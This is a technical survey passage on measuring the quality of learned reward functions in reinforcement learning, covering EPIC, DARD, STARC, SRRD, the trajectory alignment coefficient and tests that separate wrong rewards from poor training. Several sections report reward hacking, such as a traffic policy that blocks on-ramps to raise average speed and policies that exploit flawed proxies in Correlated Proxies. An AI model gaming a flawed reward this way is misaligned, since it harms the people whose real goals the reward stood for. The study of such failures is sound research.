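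Their own measure, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), adds further averages to the canonicalisation to allow for this. They tested it in settings from small grids to the strategy game StarCraft II. One test checked whether rewards inferred from the same agent's behaviour were closer together than rewards from different agents, and SRRD did better on it than the older distances. This shows that SRRD can be used to tell agents apart, but not that it predicts how much return would be lost by optimising a wrong reward.

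Nyanhongo and colleagues also suggest using direct comparisons to find rewards that are easier to learn than a sparse one but have similar optimal policies. A distance can measure how close a candidate is to the sparse reward, but not how easy it is to learn. Because the distance removes shaping, it gives equally good scores to an equivalent reward that speeds up learning and to one that slows it down.

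### Comparing whole trajectories

Comparing the returns of whole trajectories also avoids having to choose between possible and impossible transitions. Gleave and colleagues define the episode return correlation distance as the Pearson distance between the returns that two rewards give to the same set of trajectories. It needs no canonicalisation, but shaping cancels only under certain conditions.

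By the telescoping argument, a trajectory of n steps has the shaped return

G′ = λG + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

If the last two terms are the same for all trajectories, G′ is a positive multiple of G plus a constant, and the correlation is 1. Gleave and colleagues state the condition as requiring fixed start and end states. With discounting, the trajectories must also have the same length, unless the final potential is zero. With γ = 0.9, an end state with a potential of 10 adds 9 to the return of a one-step trajectory but 1.2 to that of a 20-step one. In endless discounted tasks, γⁿΦ(sₙ) goes to zero, so only the start state has to be fixed.

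The two-state example shows what goes wrong with different start states. The table gives the returns of four endless trajectories.

| Trajectory | Return under R | Return under R′ |
|---|---|---|
| Start in A, stay there | 0 | 0 |
| Start in A, go to B and stay | 10 | 10 |
| Start in B, stay there | 10 | 0 |
| Start in B, go to A and stay | 0 | −10 |

Among trajectories that start in the same state, the two rewards agree perfectly. Over all four trajectories, the correlation is only 0.71, because Φ(B) = 10 lowers both returns from B. With larger potentials, the returns can depend almost entirely on the start state. Two unrelated rewards then look identical if they are given the same shaping, and opposite if they are given opposite shaping. On PointMass, where start states are random, Gleave and colleagues found a distance of 0.56 between equivalent rewards.

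Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use only the order of the returns. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient compares a person's preferences between pairs of trajectories with the order in which a reward ranks them. If P pairs agree and Q disagree, the coefficient is

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)),

where X counts the pairs that are tied only under the reward and Y those that are tied only for the person. Like Kendall's τ, on which it is based, the coefficient runs from −1 to 1. It needs no ground-truth reward function, so it also works outside benchmarks.

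Muslimani and colleagues prove that in endless tasks, shaping preserves the order of all distributions over trajectories if and only if those distributions have the same distribution of start states. In the two-state example, a person whose preferences follow R gives R′ a coefficient of 1 if all trajectories start in the same state. If the person compares all four trajectories, the coefficient falls to 0.67, even though R′ is equivalent to R.

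In a study with 11 practitioners, Muslimani and colleagues found that participants chose rewards that led to good policies 41% more often when they had access to the coefficient. In the follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, another 11 practitioners set the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. All of them could see the returns of 15 pairs of trajectories and which trajectory in each pair an expert preferred. The six who also saw the coefficient produced rewards whose policies landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five (p = 0.042).

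The groups were small. The landing rates came from policies trained with a standard algorithm, so a participant who happened to choose weights that were easier to learn from would also have done better. The result therefore shows that the coefficient helped people write useful rewards, but not how much of the gain came from describing the task more accurately.

The coefficient's reliability also depends on how many preferences it uses. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) tests how well the coefficient predicts which trained agents the preference source will like, using up to 400 comparisons, and finds it reliable only above a certain number. The paper's main experiments collected at most 40, too few for the coefficient to help much.

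### Choosing alignment over trained-policy return

Researchers sometimes choose a trajectory measure even when they know the ground-truth reward. EARS, the method in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (September 2026), uses language models to propose features for a reward and learns their weights from preferences between imagined trajectories. The paper evaluates the rewards by the alignment coefficient, with the ground-truth reward in place of a person, on 500 trajectories with the same start state.

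They use the coefficient partly to avoid training policies, but also because they want rewards that match the stakeholder's goals, not rewards that are good for training. The coefficient measures this more closely because it reflects how a reward ranks all the trajectories, while the return of a trained policy reflects only those the reward ranks highest. In the insulin task, EARS reached a coefficient of 0.85 from a realistic written description of one objective, compared with 0.27 when a language model wrote the reward directly.

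Nobody trained a policy on the learned rewards, so poor optimisation can't have lowered these scores. Shaping can still affect them. EARS uses undiscounted returns, so a shaping term adds Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) to each trajectory's return, and this amount can vary because trajectories with the same start state can have different end states. If the task ends at sₙ, the coefficient should change, because the added term changes which behaviour is best. If only the recording ends there, an equivalent reward may score lower without good reason.

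The 500 trajectories also come from policies at various stages of training on the ground-truth reward, so they range from poor to good behaviour but include only what that training produces. A policy trained on the learned reward might behave in ways that none of them shows, and the coefficient would not reflect this.

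## Where reward distances go wrong or say too little

A reward distance, like the alignment coefficient, reflects only the behaviour in the sample it is computed on. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to show how badly this can mislead. In PointMaze, Mirage equals the ground truth except near one "mirage" state, where the reward is higher than at the true goal. This state is far from the agent, on the other side of the wall. The table gives EPIC distances from the ground truth on three sets of transitions.

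| Transitions from | Ground truth (to itself) | Mirage | Regression reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 0.00006 | 0.017 | 0.036 |
| Expert | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 0.034 |
| Mixture of the two | 0.00004 | 0.397 | 0.026 |

On the random policy's transitions, Mirage appears closer to the ground truth than the regression reward does, but new policies trained on Mirage had returns of −30.4, against −5.47 for the regression reward. On the expert's transitions, EPIC does not distinguish Mirage from the ground truth at all, because the expert heads for the goal and almost never goes near the mirage. The difference shows up on the mixture's transitions because the expert part often gets around the wall and the random part then strays from the goal.

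EPIC's regret bound still holds here, but it is too loose to be useful. The best policy for Mirage spends most of its time on transitions that have almost no weight in the sample, which makes the factor K in the bound enormous.

Retraining exposes the fault because it optimises for high reward. A random policy reaches the mirage only by accident, but a learner that reaches it once is rewarded for going back. The low returns show that this must have happened, because policies that never reached the mirage would have received the same rewards as policies trained on the ground truth, and their returns should have been close to those policies' −5.19.

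Retraining can miss such a fault too. Gleave and colleagues point out that any method that treats the reward as a black box, including retraining, gives information only about the transitions it visits. If exploration is too weak to reach the mirage within the training budget, the reward passes the test, and a learner that explores more or trains for longer may later exploit the mirage.

### Rewards for transitions that never happen

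Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions, but EPIC's canonicalisation also averages over impossible transitions. A learned reward function has no training data for these, so the values it gives them are guesses.

In the Bouncing Balls experiment by Wulfe and colleagues, one reward is random on impossible transitions. Its EPIC distance from the ground truth is 0.642, the same as the Pearson distance between the two rewards without canonicalisation. The random values don't depend on the potential, so averaging over them removes none of the shaping. For the regression reward, canonicalisation made the result slightly worse, raising the distance from 0.642 to 0.690.

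Wulfe and colleagues deliberately gave the reward networks in Bouncing Balls inputs vulnerable to this problem, including the squared distance between the two states. In Reacher, where the networks received the plain states and action, canonicalisation did remove some of the shaping, reducing the regression reward's distance from 0.371 to 0.182. The problem occurs in both environments, but it is probably larger in Bouncing Balls than it usually is.

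EPIC can treat two rewards as different even when they differ only on impossible transitions. Wulfe and colleagues accept that this is reasonable if nobody knows how the environment will change, because those transitions may become possible and the rewards may then lead to different behaviour. DARD does not guard against such changes, and it needs a model of the environment's transitions.

If the model is learned, its errors affect the result. In Bouncing Balls, Wulfe and colleagues replaced a simple constant-velocity model with a learned one, and the DARD distances hardly changed. But in Reacher, replacing the simulator with a learned model lowered the distance on the expert's transitions from 0.184 to 0.143 for the regression reward and from 0.251 to 0.210 for the preference reward. Both rewards looked closer to the ground truth than they were, because small errors in the predicted states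 changed the rewards considerably.

Skalse and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about DARD. EPIC's canonical reward is a shaped version of the original, so it defines the same task. DARD's canonical reward generally isn't a shaped version, because one of its correction terms depends on both states of a transition in a way that potential shaping cannot reproduce. It is therefore unclear whether DARD's canonical reward ranks policies as the original does. STARC avoids this problem, but it requires estimates of a policy's value in every state.

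### When noise swamps the distance

Errors in those value estimates can be large. Skalse and colleagues tested STARC in Reacher, where states and actions are continuous and they had to estimate everything from samples. They compared the ground-truth reward with four hand-made rewards. With their measures of size and distance, exact STARC distances run from 0 for equivalent rewards to 2 for opposite ones, and unrelated rewards are about 1.41 apart.

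| Reward compared with the ground truth | Exact distance | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth with random shaping | 0 | 0.897 |
| Ground truth plus a weaker second target | not known | 1.257 |
| Random reward | about 1.41 | 1.378 |
| Ground truth with its sign reversed | 2 | 1.706 |

Skalse and colleagues expected this order, and they consider the estimates good enough for ranking rewards. But the numbers themselves are not usable, because a researcher who obtained 0.9 for a learned reward would not know whether the reward was badly wrong or perfectly correct.

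They suggest that the estimates are too large because the calculation sums absolute values, which makes all noise positive. That accounts for the shaped reward but not for the reversed reward, whose estimate is too small. Independent noise in the two canonical rewards would explain both errors, because it weakens any correlation between them, positive or negative. The distance d and the correlation ρ are related by d² = 2 − 2ρ, so the estimates correspond to correlations of 0.60 instead of 1 for the shaped reward and −0.46 instead of −1 for the reversed reward. Such noise moves every distance towards 1.41, the distance at zero correlation.

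Even the ranking is reliable only if the noise affects all the rewards about equally. Heavy shaping makes the values larger and probably harder to estimate accurately, so a heavily shaped correct reward could rank behind a lightly shaped wrong one. The Reacher test included only one shaped reward, so it can't rule this out.

Missing transitions have a similar effect on EPIC. Nyanhongo and colleagues demonstrate this using an example with eight states and one action. Every transition has a reward of 1, to which they add shaping with random potentials between −20 and 20. The canonical reward should always be 0. Over 1,000 random potentials, the canonical reward for one transition had a standard deviation of 0 when the sample contained every transition, 2.84 when a third were missing and 7.36 when 77% were missing.

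The error arises because the usual estimate adds up the rewards of the sampled transitions but divides by the number of transitions that full coverage would include. If the sample contains two of the eight transitions out of a state, the average removes only a quarter of that state's potential.

In practice this can cancel the whole benefit of canonicalisation. Nyanhongo and colleagues used distances between rewards to identify which of several agents a reward belonged to. On a grid, with hand-made rewards and random shaping, EPIC was correct 69.3% of the time, and a plain correlation without canonicalisation was correct 69.8% of the time. Their distance, SRRD, reached 75.8%. SRRD can also leave some shaping behind, but they prove that the worst-case amount, relative to the size of the rewards, is a third of EPIC's. The proof assumes that almost none of the transitions possible under the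 environment's dynamics are missing.

### Small errors and large losses

A reward can also be nearly perfect on the data and disastrous to optimise, even without estimation error. For example, a reward model might be right everywhere except in one state, which the policy that supplied the data visits once in 10,000 steps. If that state's true reward is average, the model can overrate it by 14 standard deviations of the ground truth on that data and still have a correlation of 0.99 with the ground truth, because the mean squared error is only 14²/10,000, or about 0.02, times the ground truth's variance.

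That correlation corresponds to a Pearson distance of 0.07, about the EPIC distance of the preference reward that worked well in PointMaze. But a policy that stays in the overrated state gains 14 standard deviations per step under the learned reward and nothing under the ground truth. If the state's true reward is 5 standard deviations below average and its learned reward is 9 above, the correlation is almost the same, but optimising the learned reward does serious harm.

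Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a bound that shows what goes wrong. They start from a base policy, such as the one that produced the training data, and a flawed reward R̂ that has a positive correlation r with the ground truth R on the base policy's states and actions. For any policy π that stays within those states and actions,

(J(π) − J(base)) / σ ≥ (1/r) · [(Ĵ(π) − Ĵ(base)) / σ̂ − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

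Here J and Ĵ are the discounted average rewards per step under R and R̂, and σ and σ̂ are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy. χ² measures how far π has moved from the base policy. It is the ratio of how often π visits a state-action pair to how often the base policy does, averaged over π's visits, minus 1.

In the example, a policy that stays in the rare state visits it 10,000 times as often as the base policy, so √χ² is about 100. With r = 0.99, the penalty is 0.14 × 100 = 14, which cancels the entire apparent gain. A small error on the data therefore guarantees an improvement only for policies that behave much as the data do, and optimisation tends to produce policies that don't. (The bound uses raw rewards, so heavy shaping can weaken it even when the reward is correct.)

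Laidlaw and colleagues observed this failure in five environments. In each, the flawed reward correlated with the ground truth under a reasonable base policy, but training on it produced a policy worse than the base one. The table gives median ground-truth returns over five seeds. In the last column, returns are rescaled so that the base policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the ground truth scores 1.

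| Environment | Base policy | Trained on flawed reward | Trained on ground truth | Normalised return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 | −40.8 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 | −1.8 |
| Insulin treatment (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 | −18.0 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 | −1.3 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | – | – |

In the traffic simulation, the flawed reward was average speed, and the ground truth was negative total commuting time. The two are correlated when people drive normally. The trained policy made its cars block the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved fast and the cars on the ramps never arrived.

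The policies usually found states with high flawed reward and low ground-truth reward, so poor optimisation doesn't explain these results. But only the language-model experiment used a learned reward, with a larger reward model as the ground truth. The other four rewards were hand-written, so the table gives little evidence of how often learned rewards fail like this.

STARC's regret bound still holds in such cases, because a STARC distance accounts for every possible transition, however rare it is in the data. But the bound guarantees low regret only when the distance is small, and a reward model's accuracy on a test set doesn't show that it is. Skalse and colleagues note that testing can show a reward is accurate only on the test set's own distribution, and that optimisation then changes the distribution.

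### Large distances without any loss

The opposite mistake is to reject a reward because its distance is large. Path and Cliff, the two grid rewards that share an optimal policy on a dry floor but not on a slippery one, have an EPIC distance of 0.27, several times that of the regression and preference rewards in PointMaze. Yet if someone wants Path, has learned Cliff and will only ever use the dry grid, the reward error is zero because the optimal policy is the same.

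The second target in the Reacher test may be another such case. If that reward simply adds up the weighted distances to the two targets, the arm's best resting place is still the original target, because moving a centimetre away from it increases the penalty on the heavily weighted distance by more than it can reduce the penalty on the other. The reward's estimated STARC distance was nevertheless 1.257, closer to the random reward's than to the shaped reward's.

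These distances aren't wrong, because EPIC accounts for other environments and STARC accounts for other pairs of policies. A large distance is a reason to look for the behaviour on which the rewards disagree. Whether the disagreement does any harm depends on the environment and which policies the user might end up with.

### Comparing rewards without a ground truth

Every comparison so far has been against a known ground truth, which is usually unavailable outside benchmarks. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing learned rewards with each other and grouping those that are close together. They argue that a larger group is more likely to be correct because several methods have produced similar rewards.

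This argument holds only if the methods make different mistakes. Reward models trained on different samples of choices often do, which is why averaging five networks helped in McKinney and colleagues' two-room grid. But if all the models learn from the same people, and those people overlook the same fault, the models will agree on the same mistake. Jenner and Gleave (2022) are more cautious in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, writing that EPIC may help to compare and perhaps cluster rewards but "cannot tell us if any of these learned models are correct".

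Training a stand-in for the ground truth on a very large set of human judgements doesn't fully solve the problem either. The triangle inequality helps only if we know how far the stand-in is from the real ground truth, which we can't measure without having the ground truth.

A person can also inspect one reward from a group and use the regret bound to apply some of the findings to its neighbours. Shaping makes a reward hard to read, so Jenner and Gleave search for the potential that makes it easiest to read. One version of their method makes as many reward values as possible close to zero, another makes the reward change as little as possible from one step to the next, and neither needs the ground truth.

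On a 10×10 grid with a reward of 1 at the goal, Jenner and Gleave added shaping that made the reward unreadable, and their method recovered something close to the original. Rewards learned from simulated preferences or demonstrations still looked noisy after the same treatment. Because the method had worked on the shaped ground truth, they conclude that the remaining noise is real error in the learned rewards. Telling which errors matter is harder than seeing that they exist, though, and in larger environments a person can inspect only a small share of the transitions.

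### Is ease of learning part of a reward's quality?

Even with an exact distance and full coverage, a user could still object that the distance measures the wrong thing, because users deploy the policies trained on a reward function. If two rewards are equivalent but only one produces a working policy within the budget, the user has good reason to call that one better, but a distance that ignores shaping gives both the same score. In Bouncing Balls, for example, the distances did not reflect that the shaped reward trained better policies than the ground truth.

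Jenner and Gleave's method relies on the same equivalence, and they acknowledge that shaping can make policy optimisation easier or harder, so an algorithm may learn different policies from a reward and from its "equivalent" simplified version. They expect this to matter most where optimisation is difficult. In this respect, they say, equivalence under potential shaping groups too many rewards together.

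The objection also applies to rewards that are not equivalent. *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2014), a survey, describes work by Sorg and colleagues on agents with limited powers of reasoning. Such an agent may do badly at a task if it optimises the task's own reward, and better with a different one. The best reward for training is then deliberately different from the ground truth.

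Shang and colleagues similarly show that some errors in a language model's reward are harmless or even helpful. They prove that if two rewards differ only on answers that the initial policy is very unlikely to produce, the policies trained on them stay nearly the same for a limited time. A distance that gave those answers full weight would count errors that hardly affect training.

The same theorem shows why this kind of quality is hard to attribute to the reward. How rare the answers must be depends on how long training lasts. In the simplest version of the setting, doubling the training time from one unit to two makes the required probability about 22,000 times smaller. So an error that is harmless in a short run may matter in a longer one with the same reward. The initial policy also affects which errors are helpful, such as a low score for a mediocre answer.

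The main reply to this objection is that learnability depends on the algorithm, starting policy and budget as well as the reward. In Hungry Thirsty, the rankings of rewards under different algorithms were barely related. A reward that is easy to learn from in one laboratory may be hard to learn from in another, whereas two equivalent rewards remain equivalent in both. Someone who publishes a learned reward can therefore vouch for which behaviour it rewards, but not for how quickly other people's algorithms will learn that behaviour.

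If a reward is correct but slow to learn from, adding a potential can speed up learning without changing the task, as it did in the experiments by Sapora and colleagues, but no potential will correct a wrong reward. A user who picks the easier of two rewards and ignores their errors may therefore end up with errors that shaping can't fix, when shaping could have sped up learning from the more accurate reward.

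Shaping that could have been added to a reward may, however, take a lot of training to find. Sapora and colleagues trained thousands of policies to find one good potential, and a user with a single robot and a week to train it can't do that. For this user, the ease of learning that comes with the reward matters a great deal, and the return after a week's training is the right measure, provided that nobody presents it as a measure of the reward alone.

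The repair isn't available for a reward model that scores only finished answers, because shaping can't change the gaps between the scores of answers to the same prompt. A developer who speeds up training by widening some of those gaps more than others has a new reward to check for errors.

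## Tests that separate a wrong reward from a hard one

When a trained policy does badly, you can't tell from the return alone whether to fix the reward or improve the training. Researchers have published two of the five tests below, cross-scoring and exact solution, as ways to distinguish a faulty reward from inadequate training. They have also used two others, varying the training budget and algorithm and giving several rewards the same help, but usually for other purposes. The fifth, training on reshaped copies of one reward, follows from the definition of equivalent rewards.

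### Scoring a good policy with the learned reward

Cross-scoring takes the least compute of these tests and needs no further training. The researcher runs the trained policy and a policy known to be better at the task, then adds up the learned reward each collects. If the better policy collects more, training failed to find behaviour that earns more learned reward. Otherwise, the learned reward misranks the two policies.

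Ng (2022) calls this the Optimization Verification test in *Machine Learning Yearning*. In one example, a policy trained to land a helicopter with its engine off lands more roughly than a human pilot. If the pilot's landing earns more reward than the policy's, the training algorithm needs work; otherwise, the reward function does. The pilot's landing only has to be better than the policy's, not optimal. In a benchmark, a policy trained on the ground-truth reward can often take the pilot's place, and many papers already train one.

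*Advice for applying Machine Learning*, Ng's lecture version of the test, first checks the simulator. If a helicopter policy flies well in simulation but badly on the real helicopter, the simulator is at fault, and comparing rewards would waste time.

Ng also applies the test to speech recognition, where a program searches for the sentence with the highest score for a given recording. For each mistake, the developer compares the scores of the correct sentence and the one the program chose. If 95% of the mistakes come from the scores, a better search can remove only about 5% of them. A researcher can count failures by start state (the prompt, for a language model) in the same way, averaging several runs from each to reduce the effect of chance.

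Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues make a similar comparison between the trained policy and the reference policy when they repair a reward. If the original reward ranks a pair of runs the same way the judge does, their method discourages changes to the reward. Otherwise, the method mainly lowers the reward of the worse run.

### Why shaping can't change the verdict

Write Ĵ for the return under the learned reward, π_g for the good policy and π̂ for the trained one. For an equivalent reward with scale λ and potential Φ, the earlier identity gives

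Ĵ′(π) = λĴ(π) − E[Φ(s₀)].

If both policies start from the same distribution of states, the last term is the same for both and cancels:

Ĵ′(π_g) − Ĵ′(π̂) = λ[Ĵ(π_g) − Ĵ(π̂)].

Since λ is positive, the difference keeps its sign, so shaping can't change how two given policies rank, although it can change which policy training produces.

The same identity holds between the ground-truth reward and any learned reward equivalent to it. The good policy earns more under the ground truth, so it must also earn more under any equivalent learned reward. A learned reward that misranks the pair is therefore not equivalent to the ground truth, however badly training went.

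If the start states differ, the difference in returns contains an extra term, E[Φ(s₀)] for the trained policy minus E[Φ(s₀)] for the good one, which can be of any size. In the two-state example used for EPIC, R rewards being in B, and R′ adds shaping with a potential of 10 for B. A good policy that starts in B and stays there earns 10 under R and 0 under R′. A worse policy that starts in A and alternates between the states earns about 5.3 under both. If R′ were the learned reward, the test would wrongly classify it as incorrect.

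If recordings stop early, the potential left at the end of a run may differ between the policies, which can also distort the comparison.

### What each verdict leaves open

Suppose the best possible ground-truth return is 100, the good policy earns 90 and the trained policy earns 40. The table lists five ways this could happen. A researcher can observe the two policies' learned returns, but usually not the columns to their right.

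| Situation | Learned return, good policy | Learned return, trained policy | Highest possible learned return | Ground-truth return of the learned reward's optimal policy | Reward error | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reward, poor training | 9 | 4 | 10 | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Both faults | 9 | 4 | 12 | 70 | 30 | 30 |
| Wrong reward, perfect training | 5 | 8 | 8 | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| Misranked pair, correct optimum | 5 | 8 | 10 | 100 | 0 | 60 |
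| Wrong reward, training stopped early | 5 | 8 | 12 | 10 | 90 | −30 |

Scores of 9 and 4 mean that training fell at least 5 points short of the highest achievable learned return, but they don't show that the reward is correct. When the reward is both wrong and hard to learn from, perfect training would raise the ground-truth return from 40 to only 70.

Scores of 5 and 8 prove that the learned reward misranks these two policies, but they do not prove that its optimal policy is bad. If its optimal policy is correct, better training would remove the whole loss. If the reward is wrong and training stopped early, better training would lower the ground-truth return from 40 to 10.

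After scores of 9 and 4, the researcher can check for a second fault by continuing training from the good policy. If the reward is correct, the policy's learned return can rise from 9 to 10 while its ground-truth return rises from 90 to 100. If both faults are present, successful training raises the learned return from 9 to 12 but lowers the ground-truth return from 90 to 70. The reward has then ranked the new policy above the better one it started from, an error the original comparison didn't reveal. If both returns fall, training is unstable.

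### How cross-scoring can mislead

The good policy should not be one the learned reward was fitted to. The standard method Sapora and colleagues started from adjusts the reward to raise the expert's return above the learner's, so a high score for that expert may show only that the fitting worked.

The scores must also include everything that training optimised, such as SAC's bonus for varied behaviour or the KL penalty in language-model training. A good policy may collect more learned reward than the trained policy but have a lower total after the penalty, in which case training didn't necessarily fail.

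The test no longer applies once the trained policy outperforms the reference policy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues construct a small task in which the repaired reward leads to a better state than the reference policy reaches, but not to the best one. The repaired reward ranks those two states correctly, so comparing them again produces no further repairs.

A researcher can also look for misrankings before training. *CriticHack* scores the starting policy's failures and looks for any kind that scores above the runs it competes with. In its robot tasks, this check predicted where training would make wrong-object failures more common. It also led to a repair that needs no labels. The repair redraws the images of each run with the objects that the instruction doesn't mention put back in place, then scores the run again. The repaired reward passed the check and removed the increase in wrong-object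 failures.

Some diagnostics use fixed thresholds instead of a comparison policy. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) briefly train agents on shaped rewards written by a language model. They flag a possible fault if the average return under the shaped reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 0.2, since the agent may be collecting reward without finishing the task. If both are below 0.1, they flag the shaping as possibly too weak.

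These warnings take little computation, but they depend on the reward's scale. An agent with 5% success and an average return of 0.6 triggers the first warning. Multiplying the whole reward by 0.1 makes the same agent trigger the second. Wang and colleagues call the first rule a heuristic, not proof that the agent is exploiting the reward. They also found that diagnostics based on success gave false alarms on running and hopping tasks, which have no clear point of success.

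### Solving small problems exactly

In a small environment with known transitions, value iteration can find the learned reward's optimal policy. This rules out incomplete optimisation as a cause of low return. Unless several policies tie as optimal under the learned reward, any gap between this policy's ground-truth return and the best achievable is therefore due to error in the reward.

*Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) shows why this control is useful. In a 5×5 grid, the goal is eight steps from the start and pays 10. Two pits, each four steps from the start, end the episode with a penalty of 10. Every other step costs 0.1, and γ is 0.95. Jueng changed the reward for a pit to +5 and then to +20, and trained ten Q-learning agents on each version. All of them learned to go to a pit.

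The best route to the goal has a return of 6.38. If a pit pays P, the best route to it has a return of

0.95³P − 0.1(1 + 0.95 + 0.95²) = 0.857P − 0.285.

This is 4.00 for P = 5 and 16.86 for P = 20, and it exceeds 6.38 only when P is above 7.77. With the pit at +5, the optimal policy still goes to the goal, but the agents failed to optimise the reward because they kept falling into pits, which ended the episode before they could find the goal. With the pit at +20, they found the optimal policy for a wrong reward. Jueng reports having first mistaken the +5 case for reward hacking, in which agents exploit a badly written reward.

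Cross-scoring leads to the same two conclusions without value iteration. A policy that goes to the goal earns 6.38 under both edited rewards, whereas the agents earn 4.00 under one and 16.86 under the other.

The discount factor can change whether a learned reward counts as wrong or hard. Without discounting, the route to the goal earns 9.3 and the route to a pit with reward P earns P − 0.3, so the pit is optimal only if P exceeds 9.6. A pit reward of 9 therefore leaves the goal optimal without discounting, but makes the pit optimal with γ = 0.95. Many papers train with discounting and report returns without it. A researcher who wants to know whether training optimised its objective has to use the training discount in both tests.

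Jueng also compared Q-learning with value iteration on the unedited reward. After 50,000 episodes, the learned policy chose an optimal action in 98.5% of states on average, so a bug in the learning code is unlikely to explain the later failures.

Value iteration repeatedly goes through every state, action and possible next state, so it takes little compute on a grid but is impossible for most robots. A researcher can build a smaller version of a task, but it may leave out the situations in which the reward is wrong, as the easy layouts of Hungry Thirsty did.

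The solution must also be close enough to optimal. In their grid experiments, McKinney and colleagues computed slightly random policies, using a randomness setting fixed in advance. Shrinking all the rewards makes such a policy more random, so two rewards that differ only in scale can get different scores. A fully optimal policy avoids this problem.

### Training on reshaped copies

In larger tasks, a researcher can measure how sensitive training is to shaping by varying only the shaping. The researcher freezes the learned reward, makes several copies, adds shaping from a different potential to each, and trains several policies on each copy with the same algorithm, budget and set of seeds. All the copies have the same optimal policies and so the same reward error. If some copies lead to higher ground-truth returns than others, by more than seed noise can explain, the cause is how easy each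 copy is to learn from.

Suppose five copies, each run with five seeds, give mean returns of 30, 55, 60, 85 and 90, and individual runs on the same copy have a standard deviation of 5. The variance of the five means is 592.5. Seed noise contributes about 5²/5 = 5 of this, leaving 587.5, or a standard deviation of about 24 points. If two different learned rewards scored 15 points apart in this set-up, differences in shaping alone could explain the gap.

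Wang and colleagues used a similar design, with five seeds for each of five rewards written by a language model. On a task where an agent has to find a key and open a door, the choice of reward accounted for 96% of the variation, with an uncertainty interval of 66% to 100%. Their rewards were not equivalent, so this variation includes reward error. The wide interval also suggests that five copies are enough to detect a large effect but not to measure it precisely.

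In the published experiment closest to the reshaped-copies test, Sapora and colleagues compared training with and without an evolved potential. They wanted to speed up training, so they searched for one good potential instead of sampling several.

There is no standard set of potentials to sample from, and larger potentials usually produce a larger spread. The spread therefore shows how much shaping could matter, but not how much of the original reward's loss was shortfall. To estimate that, the researcher can score all the policies with the original learned reward. The policy with the highest learned return is the best available approximation of the learned reward's optimal policy, and its ground-truth return can be used to estimate the reward error. Choosing the policy with the highest ground-truth return instead could favour one that stopped learning before it reached a fault in the learned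 reward.

Returns can be similar across copies because training failed on all of them. This may happen when the goal is distant, since random potentials rarely point towards it. Clipping or a non-zero potential at the end of an episode can also spoil the test by making the copies non-equivalent. Sapora and colleagues handle the ending by adding the first state's potential minus the last state's on the final step, so that their undiscounted shaping terms cancel exactly. The test is of little use for reward models that score only finished answers, since shaping has little effect there.

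With five copies and five seeds, the test takes 25 training runs for each learned reward. Running it on one or two rewards may be enough to show whether a benchmark's score differences are large compared with the effect of shaping.

### Varying the budget and the algorithm

Reward error stays the same when the budget or algorithm changes. So if two rewards swap ranks when either changes, and noise can't explain the swap, at least one of the scores must include an optimisation shortfall. A useful report gives the budget at which the ranks swap. In the earlier example with two budgets, the correct but sparse reward A overtakes the wrong but easy reward C at about 7.9 million steps if both returns rise linearly. With another algorithm, the curves might cross at 2 million steps or not at all.

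In the results of Kharyal and colleagues, the learning curves of RbRL and R4 may cross on Quadruped-run. RbRL ended slightly ahead, with a return of 467 against 451, but R4 had the larger area under its learning curve (70,809 against 64,727), so R4's average return must have been higher earlier in training. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the rewards were still changing while the policies trained, so this example only illustrates what to look for.

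One long run gives results for all the shorter budgets, as long as the algorithm's settings don't depend on the planned length. Trying other algorithms takes more work because each needs its own runs and tuning. Booth and colleagues showed that this can be worth doing, since reward rankings in Hungry Thirsty barely agreed between algorithms.

Varying the size of the policy's network is also useful. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* constructs nine faulty rewards in four environments by giving parts of the task the wrong weights, measuring the wrong quantity, or measuring the right quantity in too small an area. With some of these rewards, the agent's behaviour changed abruptly as its capacity increased. A sweep with only a few network sizes could miss such a change or place it far from where it occurs.

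A sweep is much more informative if the researcher plots the learned return alongside the ground-truth return. When the ground-truth return peaks and then falls, the policy saved at the peak can serve as the good policy for cross-scoring. If the later policy's learned return is at least as high as the peak policy's, the learned reward misranks the two. If it is lower, training has made the policy worse on the reward it was optimising.

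This comparison could explain the decline that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues saw in the diabetes simulation. It needs only the saved policies and the frozen reward.

Curves that never cross are weaker evidence, because the largest budget may still be too small and every algorithm in the sweep may explore badly in the same way.

### Giving every reward the same help

A comparison is fairer when each learned reward has a good chance of training a policy. One option is to fit a separate shaping term to each reward, as Sapora and colleagues did, with the same search effort for all. Using the same potential for every reward would be less fair, because a potential that guides an agent towards the best behaviour under one reward may guide it away from the best behaviour under another.

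The ground-truth reward should be given a fitted potential too. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* suggests that learned rewards sometimes outperform the ground-truth reward because people shape them better. If so, their lead should shrink or disappear in this test. If the lead remains, the search may have found a poor potential for the ground-truth reward, or something other than shaping may have caused the lead.

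Fitting potentials takes a lot of compute. With a search as large as the one by Sapora and colleagues, comparing five learned rewards and the ground truth would require training 115,200 policies, not counting the final training runs.

Starting all policies from the same competent policy takes much less compute and can avoid a long search for the first reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did this in their pandemic, diabetes and traffic simulations, where each new policy began with the reference policy's weights. In their tomato-watering grid, they used random weights because an agent that started from the reference policy didn't exploit the fault in the original reward. A good starting policy can therefore hide a wrong reward by keeping the agent away from the behaviour that the reward overrates. Training from both a competent and a random start would help reveal such a fault.

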